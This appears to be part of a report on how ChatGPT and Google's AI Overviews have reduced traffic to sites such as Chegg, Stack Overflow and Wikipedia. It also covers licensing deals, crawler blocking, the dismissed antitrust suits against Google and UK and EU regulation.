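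Chegg has given two explanations for its decline. In 2023 its chief executive, Dan Rosensweig, said that students' interest in ChatGPT was hurting its growth in new customers. When Chegg sued Google in February 2025, it blamed AI Overviews and warned in its complaint of an internet in which "users never leave Google's walled garden". In October 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 percent of its jobs, citing both AI and reduced traffic from Google.

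The end of the pandemic also contributed to Chegg's decline. Fortune (2025) noted that its shares had topped $113 four years before the lawsuit, when many students were studying at home. But its annual revenue was about $770 million in both 2021 and 2022, and collapsed only after ChatGPT appeared. The return to classrooms is therefore a better explanation for growth stopping than for revenue later halving in a single year.

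ChatGPT is probably the larger of the two AI causes of Chegg's decline. Regaining Google visitors would help Chegg less than it would help a newspaper, because a newspaper has material that a chatbot lacks, while Chegg charges for worked solutions that a chatbot can write for free.

### Stack Overflow: fewer questions to learn from

Stack Overflow, where programmers ask technical questions and volunteers answer them, offers the best early measurement of how a chatbot affects such a site. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) examines posts from the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

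Posting on Stack Overflow had been declining for years before ChatGPT, so researchers estimated ChatGPT's effect by comparing the site with forums that it should have affected less. These were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and mathematics forums, because early ChatGPT was poor at advanced mathematics. Activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25 percent relative to these forums. The researchers considered this a lower bound on the effect, since some users of the comparison forums also used ChatGPT.

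Posting fell more for the most popular programming languages, which appeared most often in ChatGPT's training data. Experienced and inexperienced users both posted less. Votes on the remaining posts hardly changed, though they should have improved if ChatGPT had replaced only beginners' questions and duplicates.

Stack Overflow has since shrunk far more than the study could have measured. People asked over 200,000 questions a month at its peak in 2014 and fewer than 4,000 in December 2025, a fall of about 98 percent. Nobody has a good comparison group for the later years, because AI models now do mathematics well and programmers in Russia and China have capable models of their own. Other causes of the decline predate ChatGPT. Many common questions already had answers, moderators closed new ones as duplicates, newcomers complained of a hostile reception, and programmers had moved some discussions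 to GitHub and Discord. These can explain a slow decline, but the sharp change after 2022 is hard to explain without AI.

Programmers now ask an assistant in their code editor, so they never reach a search page that could list Stack Overflow. Google had little to do with the site's loss of visitors.

### Wikipedia: removing bots from the count

Wikipedia has no advertising, and volunteers write it. Marshall Miller of the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, reported in October 2025 that human page views in the preceding months were roughly 8 percent lower than in the same months of 2024.

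The Foundation first had to work out which visitors were human. Some bots identify themselves, and it detects others from their patterns of requests. Around May 2025 it noticed a surge of apparently human visits, mostly from Brazil. It improved its bot detection, reclassified the traffic from March to August, and found that much of the surge came from bots built to look like people. It could see the decline in human readers only after removing those bots from the count.

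The revision could also make the decline look too large. If similar bots were visiting in 2024 and the older software counted them as people, the 2024 figure used for comparison was too high. The Foundation attributed the decline to social media as well as AI, since younger people increasingly look for information in short videos.

Later evidence suggests that Google's AI Overviews do reduce visits to Wikipedia. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, the 2026 study mentioned in connection with Reddit, compared English Wikipedia articles with the same articles in other languages, whose readers saw fewer AI Overviews. It estimated that the overviews reduced daily visits to the English articles by about 15 percent.

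Wikipedia doesn't immediately lose money when fewer people visit, but it recruits editors and donors from its readers. Someone who reads a fact from Wikipedia in an AI Overview doesn't see the edit button or the request for a donation.

### What happens if people stop writing

AI answers depend on what these sites publish. A language model can explain photosynthesis from its training data, but it can't accurately describe new visa rules or the faults of a phone released last week unless someone has written about them. If AI answers take away the visitors who help fund these sites, less may be written, which would make the answers worse.

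Suppose an article costs $200 to write and each visit earns two cents in advertising. With 12,000 visits, the article earns $240 and is worth writing. If AI Overviews reduce its visits by 38 percent, as they did in the experiment when they appeared, it earns $149, less than it cost. An article with 30,000 visits would still earn $372 after the same reduction. Articles on narrow subjects therefore disappear first because they get fewer visits, and an AI system is least likely to find another source for them.

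No single AI company has much reason to prevent this, because if it paid for an article, its competitors could often learn the same facts from other sites that repeated them. In the models of creator payment, platforms had a stronger motive to keep creators in business because their AI depended on a known group of contributors.

The danger is easy to exaggerate, though. Governments publish visa rules and manufacturers publish manuals without needing ad revenue, and people on Reddit describe their mattresses for free. Programming is the clearest counterexample, because AI models became far better at it in the same years that users left Stack Overflow. Developers can train a model on code by running the code to see whether it works. Nobody can check a report of a council meeting that way, so the danger is greater for local news than for software.

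### Does a licence replace the lost advertising?

Several AI companies have bought licences from large sites. Reddit told prospective shareholders in 2024 that its data contracts were worth $203 million over two to three years. In the second quarter of 2025, $35 million of its $500 million revenue came from sources other than advertising, mostly licences. News Corp's agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth up to $250 million over five years, or around half a percent of the company's revenue. Amazon reportedly pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, about one percent of the Times's revenue. Stack Overflow signed agreements with Google and OpenAI in 2024, and some users tried to delete their answers in protest, since they had written them for free.

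Google was slower to pay publishers. Its licensing pilot now has about 400 of them, including CNN, Axios and the Financial Times. Google is also reportedly testing separate payments for content in AI Overviews and AI Mode.

The following example compares licence income with lost advertising income for two imaginary sites. It uses Chartbeat's figures for the declines at small and large publishers, and assumes that each visit earns two cents from advertising.

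| | Small guide site | Large news group |
|---|---|---|
| Search visits a year, before | 1 million | 500 million |
| Fall | 60% | 22% |
| Visits lost | 600,000 | 110 million |
| Advertising lost | $12,000 | $2.2 million |
| Licence income | $0 | $5 million |
| Net change | −$12,000 | +$2.8 million |

The large group comes out ahead because AI companies want its name and archive, and because it lost a smaller share of its traffic. The small site lost a larger share and has nobody to negotiate with, since a $12,000 contract wouldn't be worth an AI company's legal work.

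Publishers can lose subscription revenue as well as advertising. If one search visitor in a thousand bought a $100 subscription, each visit would be worth another ten cents, and the large group would lose a further $11 million. The $5 million licence would then cover less than half of its losses.

Fully compensating sites for lost advertising would be expensive for Google but possible. In the experiment, an AI Overview removed 0.23 clicks per search. At two cents a visit, that is about half a cent. Google earns roughly five cents from an average search, and perhaps half that from searches that produce AI Overviews, where people click on fewer ads. Paying every site would therefore take roughly a sixth of Google's revenue from those searches. This estimate is rough because it combines American clicks with worldwide revenue.

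Wikipedia is unusual because anyone may reuse its text without paying. Its paid service, Wikimedia Enterprise, sells fast and reliable delivery of that text in a form suited to software. In January 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers, in addition to Google. The service also addresses the cost of serving bots, which the Foundation reported in 2025 made about 35 percent of page views but 65 percent of the most expensive traffic to serve. Donations still supply most of the Foundation's income.

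### Blocking crawlers and charging them

Sites that can't get a licensing deal can try to keep AI companies out. A site can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, which parts of it they may visit, but obeying the file is voluntary. In July 2025 Cloudflare, which delivers and protects about a fifth of all websites, began to block AI crawlers by default for new customers. It can enforce the block because requests to those sites pass through its network.

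Cloudflare also began to test "pay per crawl", which lets a site set a price for crawling its pages. A crawler that has agreed to pay receives the page it requests, and any other crawler receives a message that payment is required. By December 2025 Cloudflare had blocked over 400 billion requests from AI bots, according to its chief executive, Matthew Prince. This figure is evidence that blocking works on a large scale, but it doesn't show whether anyone is paying.

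The sums may be small even if they do. If the guide site in the example has 2,000 pages and five companies each fetch every page once a month at one cent per fetch, the site earns $1,200 a year, a tenth of what it lost. Charging ten cents would cover the loss, but the companies could then crawl a cheaper site on the same subject.

Blocking AI crawlers may also reduce a publisher's human traffic. *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) estimates that large publishers who blocked the crawlers lost 14 percent of their human visitors compared with those who didn't. Chatbots send too few visitors to explain that loss directly, so the estimate may partly reflect other differences between the two groups.

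### Why publishers found it hard to refuse Google

A site can block OpenAI's training crawler and keep its place in Google Search. But Google uses one crawler, Googlebot, for both its search index and AI Overviews, so a site that blocks Googlebot eventually disappears from Google. A setting called Google-Extended lets sites stop Google from training Gemini models on their pages, but it doesn't cover AI Overviews. The "nosnippet" instruction keeps a page's text out of AI Overviews, but it also removes the preview under the ordinary link, which gives people less reason to click.

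Google announced in March 2026 that it was developing a way for sites to refuse only the AI features in Search, and that control now exists. A site that refuses can still lose clicks, because Google can write the answer from other sites. Suppose a travel site gets 40 clicks from its ordinary link and 10 from its citation in the AI Overview. If it refuses alone, the overview still appears and the site gets only the 40. If every site refused, there would be no overview, and it might get 80. The sites face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as creators deciding whether to share their work with an AI. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position, at least until other sites repeat it.

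Google says AI Overviews help websites. Its spokesperson José Castañeda told Columbia Journalism Review that people "find Search more helpful and use it more", and that this creates new opportunities for sites to be found. Agarwal and Sen's experiment found no increase in searching. In court, Google has argued that it has no duty to list publishers' content on the terms they prefer.

### Penske Media's suit

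Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, Variety and Billboard, sued Google in September 2025, seven months after Chegg did. Both accused Google of "reciprocal dealing", meaning that it used its power in search to make publishers supply material for AI answers in return.

Judge Amit Mehta, who had found in 2024 that Google illegally maintained its search monopoly, dismissed both suits on September 30, 2026. Reciprocal dealing requires an agreement, and he found that publishers had only an expectation that Google would send them visitors if they made their content free. He wrote that such an expectation "is not an agreement" but "simply how a general search engine works" (quoted in Bryant, 2026, *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed*).

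That reasoning describes the publishers' weakness exactly. They had built businesses on visitors whom Google had never promised to send.

Two newspaper companies, Helena World Chronicle and Emmerich Newspapers, had already failed with a different argument in March. They claimed that Google was tying one product to another, as a company does when it won't sell a printer unless the buyer also takes its ink. According to Press Gazette, Mehta said they were describing a sale that depended on supplying something in return, which isn't tying. He also accepted that Search and AI Overviews aren't separate products.

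Mehta wrote that he was not "unsympathetic" to publishers, but that harm from innovation was a matter for lawmakers, not antitrust law. Penske and Chegg can appeal. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports the view that the ruling leaves publishers with few options besides licensing.

The ruling didn't decide whether copyright law allows Google to copy the articles. In *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews*, Abu-Fadel (2026) notes that an appeals court recently upheld a victory for Thomson Reuters over Ross Intelligence, which had trained a competing product on Thomson Reuters's legal material. Google could try to distinguish that case, since it sends visitors to the sites it summarises and Ross sent none to Thomson Reuters.

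### British and European competition rules

Publishers have made the most progress in the United Kingdom, where the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can set rules for a dominant company without first proving that it broke the law. On June 3, 2026, the CMA required Google to give publishers effective control over how its generative AI uses their search content, and to explain that use clearly, according to the CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026). Google must also attribute publishers' content properly. Google said it would offer the new controls worldwide, Stan (2026) reported in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers*.

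A control for individual pages, due by March 3, 2027 according to techhelp.ca's *The UK just set legal limits on how Google runs search*, would let a newspaper offer its recipes to AI Overviews and withhold its investigations. A second rule will forbid Google from ranking a site lower in the UK for refusing the AI features, starting December 17, 2026. The CMA's *Google search fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026) applies to unpaid results inside AI answers as well as ordinary unpaid search results.

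Neither rule requires Google to pay. The CMA expects that publishers who can refuse will be able to negotiate better terms. But the travel site's dilemma suggests the right to refuse will help only publishers whose content Google can't easily replace, or groups that bargain together.

The European Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' work in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them appropriately, and without letting them refuse while staying in Search. Opening a case does not establish that Google broke the law, and the Commission has no deadline for a decision. The new controls may resolve the complaint about refusal, which would leave payment as the harder part of the case.
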